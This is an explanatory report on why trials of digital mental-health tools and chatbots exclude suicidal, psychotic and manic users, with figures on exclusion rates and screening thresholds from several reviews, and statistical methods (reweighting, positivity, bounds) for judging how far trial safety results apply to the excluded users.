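# Safety evidence for the suicidal and psychotic users whom mental-health trials exclude

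## Why trials leave out high-risk people, and why this matters for chatbots

A digital mental-health intervention is an app, website or chatbot meant to treat or ease a mental-health problem. Researchers usually test one in a trial, and they screen volunteers before the trial begins. *Exclusion of Participants with Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Jaroszewski, Arcese and colleagues, 2026) found that 163 of 212 trials excluded people who reported suicidal thoughts. Nobody screens the people who open a public chatbot, so someone whom a trial would turn away can start a conversation at any hour, even during the crisis that would have disqualified them.

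In this report, "high-risk users" means people with current suicidal thoughts, a recent suicide attempt, psychosis or mania. What is known about how they fare when they turn to a chatbot for support? And what evidence of safety should developers and regulators accept as adequate, when researchers cannot easily include these users in ordinary trials?

### How a trial screens people

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants to receive either the product or something to compare it with, such as a place on a waiting list or a sham app. This makes the groups alike on average at the start, even in respects that nobody measured, so a later difference too big to be luck is evidence that the product had an effect. Exclusion criteria are rules, set before the trial begins, that bar certain people from taking part. Staff apply them before assigning the groups, so the comparison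 stays fair but covers a narrower range of people.

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passing wish to be dead to a specific plan. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, typically involving delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations. Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy, in which people sleep little, think and talk fast, and take risks they would normally avoid. It occurs in bipolar disorder and can include psychosis.

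The simplest screen for suicidal ideation is a single question. Item 9, the last question on the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, asks how often in the past two weeks the person has had thoughts of being better off dead "or of hurting yourself in some way". *Depression mediates the association of healthy sleep patterns with suicidal ideation*, a study of US adults, gives the scores as 0 for "not at all", 1 for several days, 2 for more than half the days and 3 for nearly every day. The score measures how often the thoughts come, but does not distinguish a person who hurts themselves with no wish to die from a person who has a suicide plan.

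The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) is an interview for trained staff, and it does separate such cases. The form by Posner, Brent and colleagues (2009), *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, has five questions on ideation, in rising order of severity:

1. a wish to be dead
2. active but unspecific thoughts of killing oneself
3. thoughts that include a method, without intent to act
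4. some intent to act, without a specific plan
5. a specific plan together with intent

Further questions deal with attempts and preparations.

The two tools flag rather different people. *A validation study of PHQ-9 suicide item*, by Chung, Hanley and colleagues, compared them in 2,677 outpatients with mood disorders. Item 9 flagged 846 patients and the C-SSRS flagged 312. The study's accuracy figures imply that both tools flagged only about 233 of the same patients. In a similar clinic, a trial that excluded everyone who scored above zero on item 9 would therefore turn away about 600 people whom the C-SSRS would not flag and admit about 80 whom it would.

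Some teams therefore use both. In a South African pilot study of a digital insomnia treatment, *Usability, adherence and efficacy of coach-augmented dHealth cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia*, anyone who scored above zero on item 9 went on to the Columbia questions. The team excluded only people who reported specific intent or recent suicidal behaviour, whom it referred elsewhere, and people who declined to answer. Some risk remains even after careful screening. According to the letter *Reevaluating Sensitivity of Self-Reported Suicidal Ideation*, more than a third of suicide attempts and suicide deaths occur among patients who answered "not at all" on item 9.

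Methods of screening for psychosis and mania vary just as widely. The protocol for an online bipolar-disorder trial, *Web-based intervention to improve quality of life in late stage bipolar disorder*, calls for a standardised diagnostic interview to detect a current episode. The Australian trial *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking* relied on one self-report question about whether the person had ever been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. A question about past diagnoses excludes people who recovered years ago and misses people in an undiagnosed first episode.

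### Why researchers turn people away

Trials have mostly legitimate reasons for leaving out high-risk people. Researchers have a duty of care to their participants, and the ethics committees that must approve their studies hold them to it. Barnard, Dempster and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical concerns in suicide research*, interviewed 15 chairs or delegates of such committees at Australian universities. The interviewees saw the value of suicide research, but they put the protection of participants first and wanted a detailed plan for how staff would respond if someone disclosed suicidal thoughts. They were as worried about distress in anonymous surveys as in face-to-face studies.

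Such a plan is hard to carry out remotely. A researcher in a clinic can stay with a person until help arrives, but an online researcher may have only a phone number, which may be false. In *Ethical issues and practical barriers in internet-based suicide prevention research*, Bailey, Mühlmann and colleagues (2020) surveyed 15 investigators who had run online studies with suicidal people. Eight raised the difficulty of assessing and managing risk.

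A trial of a smartphone therapy for body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, gives an idea of the work involved in monitoring suicide risk. People with the condition have a high rate of suicidal thoughts. *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* (Jaroszewski, Bailen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial's 80 participants answered a short survey every week. A worrying answer sent an alert to a clinician, who had to follow up within 24 hours. Eleven participants set off twelve alerts, and the clinicians reached all but one of them within hours. Doctoral-level clinicians standing by could manage that load for 80 people, but doing the same for 80,000 would be a very different job.

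Researchers and their university may also be held liable if a participant dies, which Bailey and colleagues list among the well-documented obstacles to suicide research. Concern about liability can shape a study in ways that do little for the participant. Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020), in *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, polled a panel of scientists, clinicians, lawyers, ethicists and people who had been suicidal. About 86% opposed requiring people to promise, as a condition of enrolment, to be in treatment or to call a hotline when at high risk. The experts thought such conditions were hard to enforce and seemed meant to protect the institution more than the participant.

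It is less clear how much ethics committees obstruct trials that include high-risk people. Seven of the 15 investigators surveyed by Bailey and colleagues had problems getting approval, and six complained that committees knew too little about the safety of such research or were too averse to risk. The committee members who spoke to Barnard and colleagues described their job as helping good studies get approved. Both groups were small and made up of people who agreed to take part, so neither account shows how often committees block trials, or how often researchers exclude high-risk people in advance because they expect problems with approval.

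The last reason is statistical. Researchers prefer a uniform sample because variation between participants makes a treatment's effect harder to detect, and these effects are already small. Rennick-Egglestone (2024), in *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health*, cites a pooled effect of d = 0.33 for unsupervised digital treatments of depression. Here d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By the standard formula, a trial needs roughly 145 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If a more mixed sample widened the spread by a fifth, the same average improvement would give d = 0.275, and the trial would need about 210 people per group.

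Unstable treatment is another reason for excluding high-risk people. The Australian app trial *Adherence and efficacy outcomes in young Australians with suicidal ideation* sought suicidal young people but excluded anyone diagnosed with a psychotic or bipolar disorder in the previous 30 days. The researchers reasoned that these people would probably not yet be on a settled treatment, which could compromise their safety and adherence.

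### What exclusion costs

One investigator told Bailey and colleagues that after excluding people as "too suicidal", researchers would never really know whether the tools help or harm the people they are for. Evidence is therefore most lacking for the users whom a mistake would harm most.

Excluded people also lose a chance of treatment. The smartphone trial for body dysmorphic disorder barred anyone with active suicidal thoughts in the past month (a score of 2 or more on the C-SSRS) and anyone who had ever had a bipolar or psychotic disorder. It admitted people with older suicidal thoughts or past attempts. Jaroszewski and colleagues concede that they may have turned away four people needlessly under the suicide rule, and they warn that strict criteria can repeat the barriers suicidal people already face in ordinary care. They also warn that lenient criteria can let in more risk than the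 staff can handle. No participant attempted suicide during their trial. That is encouraging but not strong evidence, because zero attempts among 80 people is compatible with a true rate of almost 4%.

Safety procedures can keep people out of a trial even when no exclusion criterion does. Staff need a participant's name and phone number to follow up an alert, and some people want an online tool because it asks for neither. In the survey by Bailey and colleagues, five of the 15 investigators believed that the loss of anonymity had kept many potential participants away, and nine thought their samples differed from the people who would use the tool if it were freely available. Seven also noted that the safety procedures are in effect a treatment. A phone call from a worried psychologist may help participants in the comparison group as much as those in the treatment group, and the product on its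 own doesn't include such calls.

Opinion has been moving towards inclusion. In 2024 the World Medical Association revised the Declaration of Helsinki, its statement of ethical principles for medical research. According to the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024), researchers must now weigh the harms of excluding vulnerable people against the harms of including them, because default exclusion has left enormous gaps in medical knowledge. In the panel polled by Nock and colleagues, 19 of 21 experts opposed excluding anyone solely for a high risk of suicide. But they were discussing monitoring studies, which track how people feel without testing a treatment. An untested therapy adds its own risk, so the panel's view does not automatically apply to chatbot trials. Rennick-Egglestone accepts a restricted sample in early work, but says the larger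 studies before a wide release should include people who resemble the eventual users, also in their other illnesses.

### Who enrols, who stays and who turns up later

Trials can exclude high-risk people at enrolment and also remove participants who become suicidal later. The protocol for a Canadian trial, *Effectiveness of the Wellness Together Canada Portal*, bars people at risk of suicide according to the PHQ-9 and withdraws any participant who reports suicidal thoughts at one of the follow-ups, which run every four weeks up to week 24. Withdrawal may be the cautious choice for that person, but if a digital tool did make some users suicidal, this rule would end their follow-up when the harm appeared. Unless the analysts counted withdrawals as an outcome, the remaining data would make the tool look safer than it was.

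Trials also lose participants and safety data when people don't respond. In the body dysmorphic disorder trial, the clinicians withdrew one person whom they could not reach by phone or email, although this person was still using the app and doing the exercises. Of the 1,440 possible answers about suicidal thoughts, 397 were missing, and nobody can tell how many of those would have set off an alert.

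After release, both of these filters disappear, and people decide for themselves whether and when to use the product (self-selection). In a trial, researchers decide who gets access, and they usually give it when the person is well enough to fill in forms and sit through an interview. A member of the public may ignore a chatbot for months and then use it for hours a night as an illness takes hold. Because use can rise with distress, acutely ill people can account for a larger share of conversations than of users. Rennick-Egglestone warns that a digital tool may be used by people far more ill than its designers intended it for, such as people diagnosed with mild or moderate depression who are going through a severe spell. Good results from a screened sample may not hold for these users.

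### Why chatbots make the problem harder

Purpose-built chatbots are designed and offered for mental-health support. People also use general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, for support because they are cheap, always available and free of stigma, and because many of these users cannot get conventional care. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of purpose-built chatbots that generate their own replies. Most older therapy chatbots instead followed rules to choose from messages that people had written beforehand, so a clinician could check every message before release, including those for users who mention suicide. These chatbots could still misread what a user typed and choose the wrong message.

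A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, builds its reply piece by piece, choosing each piece from likely continuations of the conversation so far. Even with only ten plausible words at each step, there are 10^50 possible fifty-word replies, and every earlier turn of the conversation changes how likely each one is. No clinician can read them all in advance, so developers can only test a sample of conversations and infer how the system will behave in others. The accuracy of that inference depends on how closely the test conversations resemble those of real users, and a long exchange with someone developing psychosis is hard to predict.

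Developers of purpose-built chatbots try to narrow the range of replies. In one system that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, software scans for talk of suicide or self-harm. If it finds any, it bypasses the language model and sends a fixed message that points to crisis lines. A generative version of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, filters every incoming message and draws its answers from a curated library where it can. These safeguards restore some of the predictability of a script, but only if the software recognises the crisis, and the failures recorded in the review include missed suicidal ideation. Most procedures for referring users in crisis were underdeveloped.

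The developer of a depression chatbot can at least specify whom the product is for and recruit trial participants to match. A general-purpose chatbot has no intended patient group, and its deployment population, the people who use it after release, can include anyone. A trial that enrolled only stable adults with mild depression would cover a small part of that population.

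## How often trials exclude people, and on what criteria

The scoping review by Jaroszewski and colleagues, which *JMIR Mental Health* accepted in August 2026, gives the most detailed count for digital treatments. It describes how researchers ran 212 randomised trials published between 2005 and 2024, without pooling the results. The trials tested digital programmes for depression, anxiety and related disorders, all based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. In 163 of the trials (76.9%), the researchers excluded people for suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

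The exclusion rate was similar across the disorders treated and changed little over time. Researchers excluded people in 48 of 60 trials (80%) in the first decade and 115 of 153 (75%) in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (Those totals add up to 213, one trial too many, but the error is too small to matter.) The review does not report chatbot trials separately, so its figures describe the wider field that includes them.

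### What the published papers leave out

Of the 163 trials that excluded people on these grounds, 88 (54%) did not report how many they excluded.

To understand an exclusion, a reader needs to know both the measure (the questionnaire or interview the researchers used) and the threshold (the answer or score that disqualified a person). Only 63 of the 163 trials (38.7%) reported both.

The share of trials that named no measure rose from 4 of 48 (8.3%) in 2005–2014 to 28 of 115 (24.3%) in 2015–2024. These 32 trials are far fewer than the roughly 100 that gave no cutoff score, so about 68 trials named a measure but gave no cutoff. Jaroszewski and colleagues propose a screening and reporting framework, SAFE, under which future papers would state both the measure and the cutoff.

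Hudson, Read-Williams and colleagues found similar gaps in trials for younger people. Their 2026 review, *How the risk of suicide and non-suicidal self-injury is assessed*, covered 89 trials of treatments for depression in people aged 18 or under, including drugs, brain stimulation and talking therapies. Of these trials, 49 excluded young people for risk of suicide or self-harm. Among those 49, 26 did not report how many people they excluded, and 20 gave no criterion or method for judging the risk.

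### Why reviews arrive at different rates

Estimates of the share of trials that exclude suicidal people range from under half to 90%. The highest figure comes from Jaroszewski and colleagues' report on the body dysmorphic disorder trial, which cites earlier reviews in which 60% to 90% of digital depression and anxiety trials excluded them.

Two smaller reviews cover only online treatments for depression. *Suicide risk management in research on internet-based interventions for depression* (Sander, Gerhardinger and colleagues, 2020) includes programmes with and without human support. *The Generalizability of Randomized Controlled Trials of Self-Guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Lorenzo-Luaces, Johns and Keefe, 2018) covers only programmes that people use without a therapist. The largest count, by Miguel and colleagues (2024), covers psychological treatments for depression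 in general, and The Mental Elf's *The great unknown* summarises it. *How Many Anxious Kids in Community Mental Health Would Be Eligible* reviews trials of CBT for anxious children and teenagers.

| Review | Treatments covered | Trials | Trials that excluded for suicide risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroszewski and colleagues | Digital CBT for depression, anxiety and related disorders | 212 | 77% |
| Sander and colleagues | Internet-based treatments for depression | 24 | 71% |
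| Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues | Self-guided online CBT for depression | 21 | 62% |
| Hudson and colleagues | Any treatment for depression up to age 18 | 89 | 55% |
| Miguel and colleagues, in The Mental Elf | Psychological treatments for depression | 469 | 54% |
| *How Many Anxious Kids in Community Mental Health Would Be Eligible* | CBT for anxious young people | 81 | 46% |

Chance accounts for some of the spread. The 62% figure comes from only 21 trials, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 79%. But chance can't explain the gap between 54% of 469 trials and 77% of 212.

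Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues found little sign that online trials have stricter rules than other trials. They had expected stricter rules because researchers have more trouble helping someone in crisis from a distance. Of the online trials, 62% excluded people for suicidal risk, compared with 56% of 16 face-to-face therapy trials and 75% of 170 antidepressant trials. Neither difference was statistically significant.

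Reviewers also have to decide how to count a trial whose paper does not mention suicide risk. Hudson and colleagues counted 40 such trials as not excluding anyone and did not check the registered protocols, where some of the missing rules may be, so their 55% is best read as a minimum. Even a trial without an exclusion rule may not have included suicidal people. Of the seven such trials in the review by Sander and colleagues, Moritz and colleagues (2012) discouraged people with acute suicidal ideas from taking part, and Carlbring and colleagues (2013) did not assess suicidality, so nobody can tell whether suicidal people were in their trial.

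The figures for anxious young people suggest that exclusion is becoming more common, whereas the trend in digital CBT is flat. The share of trials with a rule against suicidal ideation rose from 31.8% in 2000–2009 to 46.2% in 2010–2019 and 85.7% in 2020–2024. But the review's percentages imply that there were only seven trials in the last period, six of which had the rule. The overall trend barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), so it doesn't support a strong conclusion.

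### Current thoughts, recent thoughts and past attempts

"Excluded for suicide risk" can also refer to different rules. Wilks and colleagues (2016) separated them in an earlier review of computerised treatments for depression and anxiety, which Jaroszewski and colleagues cite. About 33% of the trials excluded people with current suicidal thoughts, plans or intent. About 70% excluded people with recent thoughts, such as in the past two weeks, even if they had none on the day of assessment. Nearly 15% excluded people with a history of suicidality, such as a past attempt. Some trials applied more than one rule, so the shares total more than 100%.

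Trials that count as excluding for suicide risk can exclude different people. For example, a woman who attempted suicide three years ago and last thought about it ten days ago could enrol in a trial that excludes only people with current suicidal thoughts, but not in one that excludes people who had such thoughts in the past two weeks or anyone with a past attempt.

The body dysmorphic disorder trial gives an idea of how many people each rule affects. Jaroszewski and colleagues interviewed all 80 participants about their past. At some point in their lives, eight had attempted suicide, 33 had had active thoughts of killing themselves, and 52 had wished to be dead, including 20 in the month before the trial. A rule against past attempts would have excluded a tenth of this sample, and a rule against any lifetime wish to be dead almost two thirds. The trial had already turned away people with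 active thoughts in the past month, so these figures don't include them.

Among the trials for young people, the most common rule was against active suicidal ideation, such as thoughts with intent or a plan. Hudson and colleagues found it in 26 of the 49 trials that excluded people for risk. Nine excluded people for suicidal ideation without specifying what kind, and nine excluded those who needed urgent treatment. Only four excluded people for a suicide attempt in the past year, and four for an attempt at any time. The overall figure of 55% therefore does not mean that half of these trials bar anyone who has ever been suicidal.

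### What one point on a questionnaire changes

Trials that use the same questionnaire can still exclude different people. Among the trials that Sander and colleagues reviewed, Choi and colleagues (2012) excluded people who scored above 1 on item 9 of the PHQ-9, which covers thoughts of death or self-harm. Titov and colleagues (2015) excluded people who scored above 2 or had recently attempted suicide. On these criteria, someone who had such thoughts on more than half the days, which scores 2, would be excluded from the first trial, but from the second only if they had recently attempted suicide.

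The same score can also mean different things on different questionnaires. Three trials in the review excluded people who scored above 1 on the suicide question of the Beck Depression Inventory. That question measures the wish to act more than how often the thoughts occur, and a score of 1 means that a person has thoughts of suicide but would not carry them out. Someone who had these thoughts every day could still enrol, whereas daily thoughts get the highest score on the PHQ-9. Where researchers relied on a clinical interview, the papers did not make the cutoff clear.

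*Falling between the cracks* (Godinho, Schell and Cunningham, 2021) measured the effect of changing the item 9 cutoff by one point during recruitment for a trial of an online depression programme. In one period, the trial excluded everyone who scored above 0, so even an answer of "several days" was disqualifying. In the other, it excluded only people who scored above 1. The other eligibility criteria and the recruitment strategy stayed the same.

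Twice as many participants enrolled under the looser cutoff, which admitted people who answered "several days" as well as those who answered "not at all". If the two periods were otherwise alike, the strict cutoff excluded about half of the people whom the looser one would admit. Part of the difference could have another cause, since the researchers compared two periods and did not assign the cutoffs at random.

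The two samples did not differ significantly in their demographic or clinical characteristics, though Godinho and colleagues noticed some trends. This favours the looser cutoff, because it suggests that researchers can recruit faster without getting a very different sample. It is weaker evidence that exclusion does no harm to a sample, because a real difference can miss statistical significance and both cutoffs excluded everyone who scored 2 or 3. One sample included only people without such thoughts, and the other also included people who had them on several days. The study has no data on people who have them most days.

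### How many people a rule turns away

The percentages in the table are shares of trials, so they don't show how many applicants each rule excludes. Of the 49 youth depression trials that excluded for risk, 23 reported how many people they turned away for it. Hudson and colleagues list five that excluded nobody, six that excluded less than 1% of the young people, eight that excluded between 2% and 7%, and four that excluded more than 10%. The median was 2.4%. O'Dea and colleagues (2024) excluded the most, 36.7%, using the adolescent version of the PHQ-9 and a further assessment.

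The median of 2.4% may understate how many people are excluded, because it covers only those who got as far as screening. Some will have read the criteria and not applied, and clinicians may not have referred patients they knew would be refused. Others may have hidden their suicidal thoughts to get in. Sander and colleagues surveyed 13 researchers who had run online depression trials, and nine of them had excluded people for suicide risk. Four of the nine had not told applicants about the rule beforehand, because they feared that people would withhold information and that the team would then be unable to help them. Four others thought they had an ethical duty to disclose every criterion. Both positions are reasonable, but disclosing the rule lowers the recorded number of exclusions, because some people who would have been excluded at screening don't apply.

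Suicide risk is only one of many reasons why people don't get into trials. Bisby, Karin and colleagues pooled 140 trials of online anxiety treatments in *A meta-analytic review of randomized clinical trials of online treatments for anxiety* (2022) and found that on average 46% of the people who showed interest were included. The rest will include high-risk people who did not get in for other reasons. For example, six of the 21 online trials that Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues reviewed excluded anyone whose depression score was above a set maximum, which can exclude suicidal people even when suicide risk is not a criterion.

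### Psychosis and bipolar disorder

Reviewers have counted exclusions for psychosis less often. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues found that 12 of the 21 self-guided online trials (57%) excluded people with psychotic disorders or current psychotic symptoms, almost as many as the 13 that excluded people for suicidal ideation or risk. Exclusions for psychosis were more common in face-to-face trials (14 of 16, or 88%) and antidepressant trials (143 of 170, or 84%). Among the CBT trials for anxious young people, 60.5% excluded people with psychosis, a larger share than excluded people with suicidal ideation.

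The lower figure for online trials doesn't mean they enrolled more people with psychosis. A face-to-face trial usually starts with a diagnostic interview, in which a clinician may notice delusions or disordered speech. An online trial that recruits through a depression questionnaire may have no rule about psychosis because nobody asks about it. A few people with psychosis may then take part, but the researchers would not know who they were and could not report how they fared. The count is also small and predates chatbots built on large language models. Jaroszewski and colleagues' review of 212 trials covered only suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

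Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for bipolar disorder or mania. The table of criteria in the review by Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues has no row for either. A count would be difficult because many trials exclude bipolar disorder without a separate rule. A diagnosis of major depressive disorder requires that the person has never had a manic episode, so any trial that requires this diagnosis excludes people with known bipolar disorder. Trials that require only a high depression score can still include them, because people with bipolar disorder also have depressive episodes.

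Jaroszewski and colleagues screened 107 people for their body dysmorphic disorder trial and excluded four for active suicidal thoughts and three for bipolar symptoms. These numbers are too small to show how often trials across the field exclude people for either reason.

### Exclusion after enrolment

People who pass the screen can still be withdrawn later, so their results may not count. The Wellness Together Canada portal is a free, government-funded website that offers self-help, counselling and crisis intervention. Two million people visited it in its first year. *Effectiveness of the Wellness Together Canada Portal*, the protocol for its trial, describes a planned study of 2,000 adults that excludes people at risk of suicide and withdraws participants who later report suicidal thoughts. The trial therefore leaves out the people most likely to need the portal's crisis intervention.

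It is unclear how the researchers would learn of later suicidal thoughts. The protocol schedules item 9 of the PHQ-9 only at screening. The follow-up questionnaires cover anxiety, substance use, general health and daily functioning, and for depression they use the PHQ-4, a four-question form that does not ask about suicide. Unless the team planned a question that the schedule omits, they would learn only of thoughts that participants volunteered, and most people who became suicidal would probably stay in the trial unnoticed. The protocol also states that adverse events (harmful events during a study, whatever their cause) are not expected because the procedures carry minimal risk.

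If the body dysmorphic disorder trial had used such a rule, it could have removed the ten of its 80 participants who reported in at least one week that they had thought of suicide or death several times. Jaroszewski and colleagues withdrew only one person.

Trials do not usually seem to withdraw participants automatically when risk appears. Hudson and colleagues found that 36 of the 89 youth depression trials reported monitoring risk during the study. Four of these removed participants when risk appeared, and three of the four were drug trials, where there is an obvious reason to stop a medicine that may be causing harm. Twelve trials referred participants to other services or gave them crisis contacts, nine brought in a clinician from the team, and 13 did not record what they did. The other 53 trials did not report any monitoring, which Hudson and colleagues attribute mostly to poor reporting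 rather than poor care.

### Exclusion from the pooled evidence

Doctors and regulators often rely on meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials into one estimate, and the people who carry these out set exclusion criteria of their own. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, pooled 15 studies of chatbots for depression and anxiety. Their inclusion rules left out people at risk of suicide and people with psychotic disorders, among which they listed schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. (Psychiatrists usually class bipolar disorder separately, since many people who have it never become psychotic.)

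For depression, the pooled effect was g = 0.27 for rule-based chatbots and g = 0.41 for chatbots built on large language models (g is d corrected for small samples). The 95% confidence interval for the second estimate runs from −0.73 to 1.55, so it is compatible with considerable harm as well as a large benefit. Even a precise estimate would have provided little evidence about high-risk users, since the rules excluded them by design. Du and colleagues also required every study to report a depression or anxiety outcome, which would have excluded any chatbot trial that measured only suicidal thoughts or psychotic symptoms.

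A rule like this can also discard the results of lower-risk participants. Du and colleagues worked from published averages, from which individual participants can't be removed. When a trial has enrolled a mixture of people, reviewers who want to exclude the suicidal ones must either keep or drop the whole trial. The protocol for a review of CBT adapted for LGBTQ people, *Effectiveness of LGBTQ targeted cognitive behavioral therapy on mental health outcomes*, drops any study whose participants included people with current active suicidality or psychotic symptoms, though it allows passive thoughts of death. A trial that enrolled even a few such people would therefore be left out of the pooled result, along with its data on everyone else.

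## Why results from included participants do not carry over to excluded users

Leaving suicidal and psychotic people out of trials would matter little for safety if they fared with a chatbot much as everyone else does. Statisticians call a result transportable if it also holds in a population other than the one studied, and they have worked out fairly precisely what must be true for that to happen.

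Suppose that, over some period, 0.01% of the users who would have been eligible for a chatbot's trial come to serious harm, such as a suicide attempt, compared with 2% of the users the trial would have excluded. Suppose also that the excluded group makes up 5% of users after release, and that the trial measures eligible users' risk exactly, which no real trial does.

### How overall risk depends on who the users are

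The risk in the deployment population is the sum, over all types of user, of the risk for that type times its share of users:

*R* = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + *p*₃*r*₃ + …

Here *p* is a type's share of users and *r* is that type's risk. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) gives the general version, which averages the trial outcomes within each type of person, then weights each average by that type's share of the population of interest and adds the results.

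In the example with two types, the overall rate of harm is 95% × 0.01% + 5% × 2%, or about 0.11%, which is about eleven times the trial's rate. Among a million users, 95 of the 950,000 eligible people and 1,000 of the 50,000 excluded people come to harm. A regulator who applied the trial's rate to everyone would expect 100 cases instead of 1,095.

The shares can also change while the product stays the same. If distress draws excluded people in until they are 15% of users, the overall risk rises to about 0.31%, although no individual's risk has changed. (Their real share among chatbot users is a matter for usage data.)

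Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, splits the error from leaving people out of an experiment into the proportion left out and how far leaving them out changes the treatment's effect. Similarly, the trial's figure in the example is too low by the excluded share times the difference in risk, which is 5% × 1.99 percentage points, or about 0.1 percentage points. With a difference this large, the overall risk would be double the trial's figure even if excluded people were only 0.5% of users.

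### What reweighting can do

A trial that includes some of every relevant type of person doesn't need the same mix as the public, because researchers can give more weight to participants whose type is rarer in the trial than among users. Cole and Stuart (2010), whom Huang cites, used weights of this kind. Westreich, Edwards and colleagues (2017) derived a version for when the trial and the target population are separate groups. Each participant's weight is the inverse of the odds that someone with the same characteristics is in the trial. *Transporting*, a guide to these methods, describes the result as a "pseudopopulation" with the same mix of characteristics as the target.

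Suppose the chatbot trial had enrolled 10,000 people, 100 of them high-risk. At the rates in the example, about two of those 100 and one of the other 9,900 would come to harm, an overall rate of 0.03%. But high-risk people are 1% of this trial and 5% of users, so the analysis should count each of them five times and everyone else slightly less than once. This weighting gives 0.11%, the correct rate for all users.

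Reweighting can change a result substantially. Huang applies it to an experiment in northern Uganda that gave young adults cash grants for training or starting a business. In the experiment, people who received a grant did 337 more hours of vocational training than people who did not. After Huang weighted the participants to resemble the rest of the region in age, gender, education and possessions, the estimate fell to 207 hours.

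The method depends on conditions that researchers cannot fully check. One is exchangeability, which means that participants and non-participants with the same measured characteristics would have the same average outcomes under the same treatment. Dahabreh and colleagues call this a strong and untestable assumption. In the chatbot trial, the 100 high-risk volunteers would have to resemble high-risk members of the public. They might not if people willing to give up their anonymity also have more support around them.

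For results to carry over, taking part in the trial must also affect people only through the treatment, which isn't the case if the trial's clinicians make safety calls. Lu and Basu (2024) point out in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* that the treatment must also be the same in the trial and outside it. A developer who updates the underlying language model after the trial may be releasing a different treatment. These problems affect eligible users too.

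### Why a larger trial does not help

Reweighting cannot account for high-risk people when the trial bars them, because there are no high-risk participants to weight. Their weight would be their share of users (5%) divided by their share of the trial (zero), which is undefined.

The exclusions violate positivity, the condition that every kind of person in the target population had some chance of being in the trial, at least where the differences between kinds affect the outcome. A small trial can miss a kind of person by chance, and recruiting more people will usually fix that, but an exclusion criterion keeps their number at zero however many people the trial enrols. In the example, a larger trial with the same criteria would measure the 0.01% more precisely, but that figure would still be wrong for the public.

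Huang notes that neither adjusting the results afterward nor collecting more data on participants' characteristics overcomes the gap. The Ugandan experiment included only people who had applied for a grant and passed a screening. Even a perfect measure of initiative would not have shown how the grants affect people with too little of it to apply. Huang also counts dropout as a failure of this kind, since people who leave an experiment are no longer in the sample. A rule that withdraws participants once they report suicidal thoughts, such as the one in the Wellness Together Canada trial, therefore widens the gap created by the entry criteria.

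Admitting a few high-risk people is not enough for a reliable answer. Lu and Basu prove that the best achievable precision gets worse without limit as a group's chance of being in the study approaches zero. If only ten of the 10,000 participants in the example were high-risk, weighting would count each of them fifty times. The true rate of harm is 0.11%, but there is about an 82% chance that none of the ten would come to harm, and the weighted estimate would then be about 0.01%. If one did, the estimate would be about 0.5%.

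According to *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial* (2019), a trial's results can apply to excluded people if the entry criteria that kept them out have no bearing on the comparison. Dahabreh and colleagues give the example of a trial that recruits only in certain places, when location makes no difference to the outcome once other characteristics are taken into account. It is hard to argue that suicidal thoughts or psychosis make no difference when the outcome is a suicide attempt or a worsening delusion.

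Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, tested what happens when analysts ignore the gap between a trial's participants and the people its results are applied to. They took data from a real trial that had texted people an offer of either a self-sampling kit for sexually transmitted infections or a walk-in test, and deleted all the women. Among the men, 53% of those offered the kit got tested within six weeks, compared with 21% of those offered a walk-in test. They then tried to predict the effect in a simulated clinic where 57% of patients were women. They could check their predictions because the original trial had included women.

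Zivich and colleagues tried two common shortcuts. One redefines the question to cover only men, and the other drops gender from the list of characteristics that matter. Both overestimated the benefit for the whole clinic, because the kit had worked better for men. Zivich and colleagues argue that analysts who apply either result to everyone are making the strong assumption that men can stand in for women. The shortcuts look cautious only because they are simple to carry out. A company can honestly limit its claim to eligible people, but if it releases a chatbot to everyone, it has still made a decision about the people the claim leaves out.

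### What the trial alone can establish

The 2% in the example is an assumption, and researchers can't estimate it from the trial. Without it, they can still calculate the range of overall risks consistent with the trial's data. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains the method, which the economist Charles Manski set out in 1990. Researchers keep the observed results and set each unknown probability first to 0 and then to 1.

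If none of the excluded 5% of users come to harm, the overall risk is 95% of the 0.01% risk among included participants, or just under 0.01%. If all of them do, it is about 5.01%. The trial data alone are therefore consistent with any overall risk from about 0.01% to 5.01%, a range as wide as the excluded share. If 15% of users were excluded, the upper end would be about 15.01%. Nobody believes that every excluded user would come to harm, but the reasons for ruling that out come from outside the trial.

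*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) shows how such a range can narrow. By 6 April 2020, only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had been tested for the virus. Any number of the untested could have been infected, so the test results alone barely limited what the infection rate could be. But testing went mainly to people with symptoms or known contacts, so it was reasonable to assume that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. With that assumption and a plausible range for the tests' accuracy, the infection rate had to lie between 0.1% and 51.7%. Manski and Molinari think even this wide range is more informative than a single estimate that rests on assumptions nobody can justify.

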